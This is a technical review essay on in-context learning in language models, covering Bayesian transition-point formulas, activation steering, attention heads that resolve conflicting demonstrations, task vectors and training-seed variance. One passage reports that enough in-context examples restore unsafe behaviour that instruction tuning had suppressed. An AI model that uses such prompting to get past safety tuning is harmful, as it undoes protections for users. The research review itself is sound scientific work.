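p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

If each example is half as probable under a rival concept as under the right one, each example halves the rival's weight relative to the right concept's, and ten examples divide it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Every rival's relative weight shrinks in this way, so nearly all the weight ends up on the right concept.

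The proof needs strong assumptions. Documents must come from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process in which an unseen state changes step by step and determines each token. The language model must reproduce the statistics of its training text exactly, and that text must have included the prompt's concept. The prompt's format is also odd, since real biographies rarely follow "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi", so each example must reveal more about the concept than the format obscures. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and the networks learned from examples in the prompt. The theory also implies that the inputs carry information about the task, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that random labels do little harm.

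Reversed sentiment labels are presumably rare in training text, so the model initially gives that pattern very little weight, and the examples have to provide enough evidence to overcome this. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) similarly argues that uncertainty about the task limits what a model can do with a prompt, however good its pretraining.

### The transition point

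Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this idea into a formula for the number of examples. They consider just two concepts: *c*, the behavior that the examples show, and *c′*, anything else. If *x* stands for the examples, Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two as

p(*c* | *x*) / p(*c′* | *x*) = [p(*c*) / p(*c′*)] × [p(*x* | *c*) / p(*x* | *c′*)].

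Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The first term is the prior in log odds, *b*, which is negative if training favors *c′*. The second is the evidence from the examples. If every example fits *c* and counts against *c′* by the same amount, the evidence is proportional to the number of examples, *N*.

Real models gain less from later examples. Earlier studies had found that a model's prediction error on the *n*th example falls roughly as *n*^(−α), and adding up these terms from 1 to *N* gives approximately *N*^(1−α)/(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the evidence grow as *N*^(1−α), following a derivation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. The result is

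log odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α),

where γ is the strength of the evidence and α, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later examples. (One intermediate equation in the paper has the opposite signs, apparently because the paper uses two conventions for the function that converts log odds to probabilities.)

The discount is an empirical finding. It doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, because an ideal learner would give independent examples equal weight. Tong and colleagues calculated that the evidence grew linearly with the number of examples in a controlled task where they could set how often an example distinguished the right rule from competing ones. A discount makes sense when examples overlap, because a tenth question about callousness adds little information to the first nine.

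Converting the log odds to a probability gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + γ*N*^(1−α))).

Plotted against *N*^(1−α), this curve is S-shaped, because a step in log odds moves the probability most near one half. Going from −4 to −3 adds 3 percentage points, while going from −0.5 to 0.5 adds about 24. The model switches from favoring *c′* to favoring *c* where the log odds are zero, at the transition point

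N* = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence is the square root of *N*. A prior of *b* = −4 gives a transition point of 4² = 16 examples, and *b* = −6 gives 6² = 36.

| Examples | Probability if *b* = −4 | Probability if *b* = −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 12% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 27% | 5% |
| 16 | 50% | 12% |
| 25 | 73% | 27% |
| 36 | 88% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 88% |

Without examples, both models would almost never show the behavior, so a casual test could miss the difference between them. But one needs more than twice as many examples as the other to reach its transition point. Without the discount, the transition points would be 4 and 6, so the discount greatly increases the number of examples needed to overcome a strong prior. The discount also makes N* hard to estimate, because N* is sensitive to α. For *b* = −4, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 doubles the transition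 point to 32, and α = 0.7 puts it at about 100.

The change is also less sudden than an S-shaped curve suggests. In the *b* = −4 column, each additional example adds two or three percentage points all the way from 0 to 25. The switch looks sharper on the logarithmic axes that papers often use.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula by asking models whether a given statement was something they would say. The answers in the examples were those of a persona, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who thinks life has no meaning. The persona would answer "yes" to half the statements and "no" to the other half, so a model couldn't match it by repeating one word. The researchers gave instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B up to 128 examples.

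The researchers also varied activation steering, a method that changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activations. They took the average activations for answers that matched the persona, subtracted the average for answers that didn't, and added *m* times the difference at one layer. The full formula is

log odds = *am* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α),

where *a* is the model's sensitivity to the vector. The steering term doesn't depend on the examples, so steering works like a change of prior from *b* to *b* + *am*. In the worked case with *b* = −4, steering that adds 1 to the log odds moves the transition point from 16 to 9, and steering that subtracts 1 moves it to 25. A fixed amount of extra evidence would do the same, so calling this a change of prior is an interpretation. It also holds only for moderate steering. Very strong steering pushed the probability toward 50 percent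 whatever the examples showed.

For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. They left out a few neighboring steering strengths at a time and used the rest to predict the probabilities at those strengths. The predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For transition points, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The formula did about as well on flipped-label sentiment. It also fitted Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples.

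These correlations are high, but they don't test the most useful prediction, which is how a model would behave with a hundred examples based on measurements with five. The held-out results included unseen steering strengths but no unseen numbers of examples. Many of the results are also close to 0 or 100 percent, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit.

The choice of tasks also helped the formula fit. Bigelow and colleagues picked behaviors they expected models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, which suits a formula where the probability always approaches 1 as examples accumulate. The formula can't reproduce the result from Kossen and colleagues, who found that models given flipped labels eventually stopped catching up.

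Each fitted value is an average over 100 random sets of examples, and the paper notes that the formula describes averages better than individual results. An average of 50 percent could mean that every prompt left the model evenly split between answers, or that half the prompts changed its answer completely and the other half had no effect. The difference matters to anyone concerned with a particular prompt.

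### When some examples point the other way

All the examples in these tests agreed with one another. The derivation extends easily to mixed prompts, though, because it counts the labels that contradict each concept. If there are only two possible answers, every example against *c* is an example for *c′*, and the formula becomes

log odds = *b* + γ(*N*_for − *N*_against)/*N*^α,

where *N* is the total. This follows from the paper's assumptions, but Bigelow and colleagues did not test it.

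With *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 as before, 24 examples for the behavior and none against give evidence of 24/√24 ≈ 4.9 and a probability of about 0.71. With 36 for and 12 against, the lead is still 24, but the evidence falls to 24/√48 ≈ 3.5 and the probability to about 0.37. Without the 12 counterexamples, the probability would be 0.88. Twelve supporting examples alone would also give 0.37, so in this case each counterexample cancels two supporting ones.

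If three in four examples support the behavior, the transition point moves from 16 examples to 64. If the examples are split evenly, the model stays at its prior no matter how long the prompt gets.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, adapted the original formula to mixed prompts differently. They arranged words in a grid or a ring, generated text by moving at random between neighboring words, and gave Llama-3.1-8B text that mixed the two arrangements in set proportions. Their version of the formula counts the examples that support a pattern without subtracting those that support its rival. In the case with 36 examples for and 12 against, it would give a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.37. With three supporting examples in four, it would put the transition point at about 21 instead of 64.

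Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that the grid's transition point came later as the share of ring text grew. Both versions predict a delay, so this result doesn't show which way of counting is right. The researchers argue that simple copying of earlier word pairs couldn't explain the delay. That seems too strong, since a copying mechanism would also need a longer prompt if fewer of the pairs came from the grid. Their better evidence comes from the model's activations, and they conclude that copying and inference about the underlying structure both contribute.

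Task superposition is a more serious problem for the mixed formula. Suppose the model has no prior preference (*b* = 0) and three of every four examples support *c*. With the same constants, the formula gives *c* a probability of 0.73 after 4 examples and 0.98 after 60, while a model that matches the proportions would stay at 0.75. Xiong and colleagues observed something close to matching. They regard superposition as support for the Bayesian view because the output looks like a weighted average over tasks. But to match the proportions, a Bayesian learner would need a third concept for prompts that mix tasks, and the formula includes only two.

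Models don't always match proportions either. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave the results of up to 100 coin flips to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and measured the probability each model assigned to heads on the next flip. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the Bayesian answer is (75 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 75 percent. Small models often stayed too close to 50 percent, while larger ones frequently went too far toward 0 or 100, as if the majority result were the rule and the rest were noise.

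### Other curves fit about as well

A good fit doesn't show that a model is doing Bayesian inference, because other curves may fit too. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared several. Their own curve also comes from Bayes' rule. For two tasks, it implies that the log odds after *n* examples are

log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + *Kn* log(P⁺/P⁻).

The ρ terms are the priors of the right task and its alternative, the P terms are the probabilities the two tasks give to each example, and *K* measures how much the model learns from each example. The formula is that of Bigelow and colleagues without the discount, since *n* appears to the first power. This version does allow for a ceiling, because the predicted probability levels off at P⁺ instead of 1.

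Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian curve with two power laws and a logistic curve, none of them derived from Bayes' rule. Using data from small models trained on artificial text, they fitted each curve to the first 5 percent and predicted the rest, a test of extrapolation that the persona experiment lacked. The Bayesian curve had the lowest error relative to the average probability, 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative.

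The advantage disappeared when Arora and colleagues fitted the curves to seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Average errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the simple power law, with the Bayesian curve at 0.163, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They therefore say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

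The Bayesian curves still have the advantage of interpretable constants. Arora and colleagues fitted theirs to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that tuning had lowered the prior for unsafe behavior, but enough examples still brought the behavior back. In the worked example, this is like moving *b* from −4 to −6, which delays the transition without preventing it. But in their small models, preference training changed the probabilities within each task as well as the prior, and all the curves fitted worse as training continued.

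### A consistency test that models fail

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, a condition that every Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin and gives heads a 60 percent chance on flip 51. It then generates flips 51 to 99 and predicts flip 100. If the model is Bayesian, its prediction averaged over many such runs must still be 60 percent, because the generated flips add no information about the coin.

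Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. After 50 real flips, most models met the condition over the next 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over the next 100 flips. Most models also failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve. They conclude that in-context learning in these models, all released by 2023, is not Bayesian.

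This failure matters less for the formula than it might seem. Falck and colleagues point out that small errors can build up when a model generates a long sequence, but the formula concerns a single answer after *N* examples supplied by someone else. Sensitivity to order is a bigger problem. According to the formula, reordering the examples in a prompt shouldn't change the answer, but it often does. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over random sets of examples, which hides these differences.

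Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that it makes predictions only slightly worse. They measure the loss in predicting the next symbol relative to an ideal Bayesian. After 256 zeros and ones, this loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14B version (a fair coin flip carries one bit). They also prove that averaging a model's predictions over different orders can only reduce the expected loss, which partly justifies working with averages.

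I would consider those low losses weak evidence on their own, because after 256 symbols simple counting gives almost the same probabilities as Bayes' rule.

With only a few symbols, the two methods differ, and the Qwen models came closer to Bayes than to pure counting. Part of that result is easy to achieve, since counting gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet.

In other measurements, updating is roughly Bayesian but often too large or too small. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, attribute most of the deviations on coin flips to poor priors rather than faulty updating. The formula can represent a poor prior with a different value of *b*. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), consistency with Bayes' rule rose with the logarithm of model size (a correlation of 0.906), but every model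 changed its probabilities too little. Samanta and colleagues' larger models changed theirs too much, so the size of the error must depend on the task. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that updates in repeated games became less Bayesian as play went on. They also became smaller, much as the discount α would predict.

On some tasks, a model may hardly update at all. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used a task with five rounds, in each of which a model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred. Without further training, Gemma-2 9B agreed with the ideal Bayesian recommendation about as often as if it had guessed at random. Fine-tuning on the users' true choices raised agreement to 69 percent, while fine-tuning on a Bayesian program's recommendations,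 including its mistaken early guesses, raised it to 84 percent.

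## Where inside the network is the conflict settled?

The formula in the previous section adds a prior to the evidence from the examples, but it doesn't show where in the network this happens. Researchers can look for the location in open models, whose internal activations they can read and change. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer updates these numbers by adding the outputs of its attention heads and of a block called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

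A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as the operator in the examples, from the hidden state at one layer. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's final step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. This shows roughly what the model would answer if the remaining layers did nothing. Ablation removes a head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output. Patching replaces the output with what the same head produced on another prompt. Probes and the logit lens can find information that the model never uses, so evidence about causes must come from ablation, patching or some other change to the computation.

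### Late heads that copy false labels

The best-known early result is from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave 11 models of up to 20 billion parameters as many as 40 demonstrations whose labels were all wrong in a consistent way. With two labels, this is the flipped-label test. In the early layers, accuracy on the true labels, measured with the logit lens, rose much as it did with correct demonstrations. In the later layers, it fell when the demonstrations had false labels. In GPT-J, accuracy under the two conditions diverged at layers 13 to 14 on all but two datasets.

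Zeroing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy with false labels from 37.4 to 47.7 percent and lowered its accuracy with correct labels only slightly, from 65.5 to 64.0 percent. Zeroing just the attention heads in those layers worked almost as well, while zeroing just the MLPs had almost no effect. The effect of zeroing late layers was clearest in GPT-J. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, it raised accuracy by 0.9 points, less than the standard error.

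To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues used a toy task in which a prompt might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". They looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier items from the same class as the new one. When the new item is "beet", such a head attends to the earlier "sport" labels and makes "sport" more likely. Removing the five highest-scoring heads from GPT-J closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between false and correct demonstrations, averaged over 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads barely helped. This is causal evidence that the heads contribute to the gap, and it extends beyond the toy task, which was not one of the 14 datasets. But when only half the labels were false, so the demonstrations contradicted one another, removing the same five heads closed only 15 percent of the gap, and on some datasets the gap grew.

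The right answers in the middle layers seem to depend on the ordinary meaning of the label words. In another test, a film-review task used "A" and "B" as labels instead of "Positive" and "Negative", and stopping early no longer gave better than chance accuracy. This suggests that the logit lens picks up the prior before the late heads have added what the demonstrations show, rather than a truth that the model later overwrites.

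Liu found a similar pattern in a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, using demonstrations that were all labeled "cat". For descriptions of dogs, the logit lens favored "dog" almost every time at layers 9 to 11 and never by layer 14. But Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so a layer that favored "dog" for every input would also have scored 100 percent.

Liu's patching experiment on Pythia-1B is stronger evidence. Replacing the attention outputs in three layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8 to 43.1 percent, close to the 44.3 percent that the balanced prompt produced. Patching four of the model's 128 heads recovered 88 percent of the difference. But zeroing the heads that most promoted "cat" did not restore "dog". Patching may have worked where zeroing failed because it also brings in information from the balanced prompt.

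### How demonstrations and word meaning add up

Gao and Gao traced the path from demonstrations to answer in three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They report that the hidden state at each label token holds both the label and the class of the sentence before it. About twenty heads in the middle layers put the class there. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers, which they call readers, find the labels attached to sentences of the same class and copy them. The readers resemble the heads that Halawi and colleagues found, but there are far more of them.

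No single reader has much effect in Qwen3-4B. Removing the most important one lowered the log odds of the right label by 0.09, while removing twenty together lowered them by 0.74. Gao and Gao also doubled the output of three readers, which helped, but amplifying them further did not make up for removing seventeen others. If this holds for older models, it would explain why removing five heads from GPT-J closed only part of the gap.

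They then used labels with a meaning, such as "animal" and "food", and swapped them in half the prompts. Let *R* be the part of the log odds that follows the demonstrations and *P* the part that follows the meaning of the words. The log odds of the demonstrated label are then

normal labels: *R* + *P*
flipped labels: *R* − *P*

In the three models, *R* was between 2.7 and 2.9 and *P* between 2.2 and 2.7. With *R* = 2.8 and *P* = 2.5, for example, a model gives the demonstrated label a probability of 99.5 percent when the labels are normal and 57 percent when they are flipped. A score near 50 percent on flipped labels can look like guessing when it comes from two strong influences that nearly cancel out.

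Any two numbers can be split into *R* and *P* this way, so the split alone doesn't prove that the model has two mechanisms. Interventions provide better evidence. Removing most of the model's MLPs lowered the log odds by 3.8 when the labels were meaningful words and by only 1.1 when they were arbitrary symbols, which suggests that word meaning affects the output through a route largely separate from the readers.

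Gao and Gao also compared four sizes of one model family, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In models that followed flipped labels better, the brake heads, which work against the most recent label, also did more to reduce the influence of word meaning. This may partly explain why larger models override their priors more easily, but it is a correlation across four models.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, find a different division between attention heads. One group recognizes the task by moving the hidden state toward the task's possible labels, and another turns the hidden state toward the correct one. Ablations support this division. It would help explain why Min and colleagues saw so little harm from random labels, since random labels still show a model the possible answers.

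### One wrong example among several

In the tests so far, the demonstrations mostly agreed with one another. Jiao and colleagues studied prompts with one corrupted example, the setup that lowered their models' accuracy by an average of 16 points. They trained a probe for each operator at every layer. On these prompts, the probes detected both the correct and the corrupted operator, most clearly from about layer 5 to layer 20.

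They interpret this as the model encoding two competing rules. The result is less surprising given that they trained the probes to count an operator as present even if only one of four examples used it. Such a probe detects whether an operator appears at all, so it will respond to the corrupted example if the layer retains any trace of it, whether or not the model is treating that operator as a possible rule for the question.

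The logit lens results are more informative about the choice. Jiao and colleagues asked the model to name the operator and read the probabilities layer by layer. The probabilities of the correct and corrupted operators both stayed near zero through the early layers, then rose together in the late ones. When they first became noticeable, each was about 2.5 percent. A few layers later, the correct operator had 37 percent and the corrupted one 19 percent. After that, the corrupted operator kept roughly 35 to 45 percent of their combined probability. The late layers made the model more confident overall but did little to settle the conflict in favor of the majority.

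Jiao and colleagues propose that the conflict arises in one phase and the model resolves it, sometimes wrongly, in a second. They define a score to find the heads involved in each phase.

A vulnerability head attends strongly to one demonstration and changes its output a lot when that demonstration is corrupted. Let *A* be the average attention the head pays to the tokens of that demonstration from the last token before the answer, and let *o* be the head's output there. Its sensitivity is

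*S* = ‖*o*(corrupted) − *o*(clean)‖ / ‖*o*(clean)‖,

and its vulnerability score is *A* × *S*. A head that pays a lot of attention but whose output hardly changes scores low, as does one that changes a lot but pays little attention.

A susceptible head loses much of its preference for the correct rule when one example is corrupted. Its score is

(support for correct − support for corrupted rule, clean prompt) − (the same difference, corrupted prompt),

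where support means the head's direct contribution to the model's score for that rule's name. If a head favors addition by 0.6 with a clean prompt and by only 0.1 after one example is corrupted, its susceptibility score is 0.5.

In Qwen3-4B, vulnerability heads were mostly in the early and middle layers and susceptible heads in the late ones. But the susceptibility score favors late layers because it counts only what a head adds directly to the answer. Gao and Gao found that in the base version of the same model, heads in the last six layers wrote most of the answer directly, but much of what they wrote came from readers in earlier layers.

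Jiao and colleagues tested whether these heads cause errors by removing the highest-scoring ones and measuring accuracy on the operator task with one corrupted example. The table gives the relative change in accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | Heads removed | 5 heads | 8 heads | 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | vulnerability | 1.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| | susceptible | 10.3 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
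| | random | −0.9 | −2.3 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | vulnerability | 0.0 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| | susceptible | 0.9 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| | random | −0.7 | −2.2 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | vulnerability | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| | susceptible | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| | random | −0.4 | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | vulnerability | 3.9 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| | susceptible | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| | random | −0.9 | −2.6 | −4.9 |

The paper's abstract mentions improvements of over 10 percent, but only two of the 24 targeted ablations achieved that. Eighteen produced gains below 5 percent, including all twelve for the two largest models, and several of those gains are no larger than their reported uncertainty. The gains are also relative, so at an accuracy of 75 percent, the best result would add about eight percentage points.

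Still, all but one of the targeted ablations helped, while every random ablation hurt. This is reasonable evidence that the heads contribute to the errors, but in the larger models they can account for only a small part of them. Similarly, in Qwen3-4B, removing the top five susceptible heads undid about a fifth of the extra uncertainty that the corrupted example had caused, and removing the top five vulnerability heads undid about 6 percent.

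Susceptible heads seem to do a similar job in both of Jiao and colleagues' tasks. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 were the same for operators and for invented words, compared with 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads. Both overlaps are larger than chance would predict, since two random sets of 20 from the model's 1,152 heads would share fewer than one on average. Removing susceptible heads chosen on the invented words also helped on operators, though the gain was small. Removing ten improved accuracy by an average of 3.8 percent across the models, compared with 3.2 percent when the ten were chosen on the operator task itself.

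### Hidden states between two tasks

Another approach is to study the hidden state as a whole. Earlier work found that a model's hidden state after a few demonstrations contains a task vector, which summarizes the demonstrated task. Adding that vector while the model processes a new input can make it perform the task without demonstrations.

Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors from Llama-3 8B using prompts that mixed several tasks. When half the examples translated numbers into French and half into German, the resulting vector lay roughly halfway between the vectors for the two tasks. With equal numbers of French, German and Italian examples, it lay near the middle of the triangle formed by the three tasks' vectors.

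They then tested whether a blend could cause task superposition. For two tasks with vectors *V*₁ and *V*₂, they computed

λ*V*₁ + (1 − λ)*V*₂

and patched the result into the model as it processed a new question. The model spread its probability over both tasks' answers, and the balance shifted with λ. A blend is therefore enough to produce superposition. It doesn't fully explain it, because the patched model gave more probability to irrelevant answers than a model with real mixed examples, and its probabilities followed λ less closely. Real examples must give the model information that the blended vector leaves out.

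Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, turn this into a way of reading a model's position between tasks. They define a task vector as the average hidden state for one task minus the average over all tasks. For three tasks, the hidden state is approximately

general average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + a term for the current token,

where the θs are the task vectors and the βs are weights that add up to one. In small transformers trained from scratch on problems such as predicting a loaded die, the weights closely followed the Bayesian probabilities of the three tasks.

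The weights also affected what the models predicted. When Yan and colleagues replaced them with randomly chosen weights, the models' outputs moved toward the mixture of predictions given by the new weights. In a test with sequences of linked symbols, the mismatch with that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the task vectors to the wrong tasks, the mismatch stayed between 0.14 and 0.20, so the effect depended on which vector was used for each task.

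Yan and colleagues have only observational evidence for a full-sized language model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements from one of three personas, using the same data as Bigelow and colleagues. At layer 6, the weight on that persona rose from one third to 0.95 as the statements accumulated. They did not steer the model with the vectors, and nobody can compute the correct Bayesian probabilities in this case. Each prompt also contained only one persona, so the experiment did not test how the model handles conflicting ones.

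When examples conflict, a weight of 0.75 on one task could mean that the model is 75 percent confident that the task applies throughout, or that three quarters of the examples come from it. Measuring the weight as the prompt grows could distinguish these cases, because the weight should keep rising toward 1 only in the first.

Models can also use a context in ways that don't involve task vectors. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found one circuit in two-layer transformers that identifies a memorized task and a separate one that copies patterns from the context. Which circuit a model uses depends on its training.

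### Heads that serve both memory and context

Jin, Cao and colleagues proposed in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) that when a false statement in the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, some attention heads supply the memorized answer and others supply the prompt's answer. They called these memory heads and context heads and located them in the later layers. Removing memory heads could make a model rely more on the prompt, and removing context heads could do the opposite.

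Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same head can favor the model's memorized answer or the answer in the prompt, depending on the rest of the prompt. They gave a small Gemma model a false claim about a country's capital, either as a single sentence or as a coherent passage with supporting detail, and then asked for the capital. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer in the single-sentence version, so these looked like memory heads. When the prompt contained the passage, removing two of the four lowered that probability by 0.17 and 0.13.

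This also limits what researchers can achieve by removing heads. With the false passage, the model gave the memorized answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the one head with the largest effect raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing each of them individually had raised it.

A two-layer transformer that Li and colleagues analyze mathematically shows how one head can hold both functions. Its second-layer head can attend either to a word it should copy from the prompt or to the subject of a memorized fact. Let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be its attention scores for copying and for recall, and let *C*₃ and *C*₄ be how strongly it then writes each answer. The model gives the memorized answer when

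e^(*C*₁) × *C*₃ < e^(*C*₂) × *C*₄.

Suppose *C*₁ = 3, *C*₂ = 2 and both answers have a writing strength of 1. The comparison is then about 20 to 7, so the model copies from the prompt. If the memorized answer's writing strength rises to 3, the comparison becomes about 20 to 22, and the model gives the memorized answer even though its attention hasn't changed.

The copying also depends on a head in the first layer. If researchers remove that head, the second-layer head stops copying and produces the memorized answer instead. If they removed both heads because both looked like context heads in the original run, they would also lose the memorized answer.

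Li and colleagues use this insight in a method that runs the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few selected heads, and the second adds scaled versions of those outputs back in, so that changes to early heads can't alter what the method adds later. With false passages, the Gemma model's average accuracy on six kinds of fact rose from 0.2 to 73.4 percent. A single-run version reached 52.7 percent. They chose the heads using four examples about capitals, and the same heads worked for facts such as book authors and company founders.

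The memorized answer must therefore still be recoverable inside the model even when the model almost always repeats the false one. This result is causal, but it doesn't identify a place where the model normally selects one answer over the other.

### Short prompts and small models

Most of this evidence comes from prompts with a dozen demonstrations or fewer. Gao and Gao used prompts with twelve demonstrations to fit a formula for how much attention each reader head gives to matching labels. The formula worked for prompts with fewer matching labels, but with eighteen demonstrations it overestimated the attention of more than 90 percent of heads. One head gave 18 percent of its attention to matching labels when there were six and 19 percent when there were nine, so each label got less as their number grew. A limit on total attention could partly explain why later examples add less evidence,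 though nobody has tested this.

Models may also look up facts differently in long prompts than in short ones. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2026) studied how nine models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list of people and what they love. With short lists, models largely find the name by its position. As the list gets longer, this becomes unreliable for items in the middle, and models rely more on other methods, such as finding the name through the word "pie". The attention heads that explain errors in a short list might therefore explain little about errors in a history with hundreds of outdated values.

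Gao and Gao found that all three of their models used the same overall method, but each used different heads for it. Two heads largely handled one function in Qwen3-4B, while many heads shared it in the other models. Researchers would therefore have to search for the right heads in every new model before they could remove or adjust them.

Most of the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer. None of the experiments examines the internals of a frontier model or follows a conflict through a long chain of reasoning. Jiao and colleagues let their models reason when they measured accuracy, but changed the prompt to ask for the operator directly when they used probes and the logit lens. When a model reasons in writing, it may settle the conflict partly in the text it produces, which measurements at a single token would miss.

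## Does training determine which pattern a model follows?

Training can produce models that use different methods but give the same answers on every ordinary test. In that case, we can't use their scores to predict how each will respond to conflicting patterns.

Part of the difference between models comes from chance. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with a model fine-tuned under two seeds. Both versions score 60 percent, but only 20 percent of their predictions overlap. This is the lowest overlap possible, because two models that are each right on 60 percent of the questions must both be right on at least 20 percent.

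### Two rules that always agree

When a text gives several values for one fact, the newest value is often also the one it states the fewest times. A model trained on such text could learn to pick either the newest value or the rarest. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) built an artificial language in which these two rules give the same answer in every training document.

Liao and Liang trained a 26-million-parameter transformer on documents in which the value of a fact changes. Each document has 45 to 55 short statements that assign values to facts, followed by a question about one of the facts. The document repeats an old value for that fact several times and later states a new value once. The correct answer is the new value. Values change from document to document, so the model can't memorize them. The 25 training settings combined 3, 5, 8, 12 or 16 copies of the old value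 with five ranges for the number of statements between the update and the question. Liao and Liang used three seeds per setting, and all 75 runs reached at least 99.9 percent accuracy on new documents of the same kind.

To separate the rules, Liao and Liang edited the test documents. Suppose the values for Anna's office, leaving out unrelated statements, are

12, 12, 12, 40.

The edit changes them to

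12, 40, 40, 40.

The newest value is still 40 and the document is the same length, but the rarest value is now 12. A model that takes the newest value should be unaffected. One that relies on rarity should shift toward 12, and one that favors repeated values should shift toward 40.

For each document, Liao and Liang measured how the edit changed the log odds of the old value against the new one:

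Δ = log[*p*(old)/*p*(new)] after the edit − log[*p*(old)/*p*(new)] before it.

Their main score is the percentage of documents in which Δ is positive. A score near 100 means the model responds to rarity, and a score near zero means repetition makes a value more likely. A score around 50 means the edit has no consistent effect, as we would expect from a model that takes the newest value. As a control, they made the same edit to a fact the question wasn't about, and Δ stayed within 0.015 of zero.

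### Same data, different seeds

In 13 of the 25 settings, the three runs differed by more than 30 percentage points on this score. The largest difference was 87.9 points, far beyond the sampling error of at most 2.5 points. The table shows five of the settings.

| Copies of the old value | Typical number of statements after the update | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 9.8 | 47.7 | 97.7 |
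| 3 | 5 | 12.6 | 97.2 | 27.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 78.1 | 17.5 | 96.7 |
| 8 | 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

A researcher who had only one run from the top row could have drawn a confident conclusion that another run would contradict. More test documents wouldn't have helped, because the trained networks themselves differ. Repeating a run with the same seed reproduced it exactly.

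However, the score counts only the direction of each change, and some of the changes are tiny. In the top row, the edit lowered the odds of the old value in a typical document by about 2 percent for seed 0 and by even less for seed 1. For seed 2, it typically raised them two- to fourfold. So repetition barely affected two of the three networks, which is consistent with a newest-value rule, and the third was sensitive to rarity. The difference between the scores of 9.8 and 47.7 therefore matters much less than the difference between either of them and 97.7.

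The score can also miss differences between runs. In the fourth row, all three runs score above 98, but the edit raised the odds of the old value about 1.8-fold for seed 0 and more than 60-fold for seed 1. Even a large shift in the odds may not change the answer, because these models start out giving the correct value a much higher probability than the old one.

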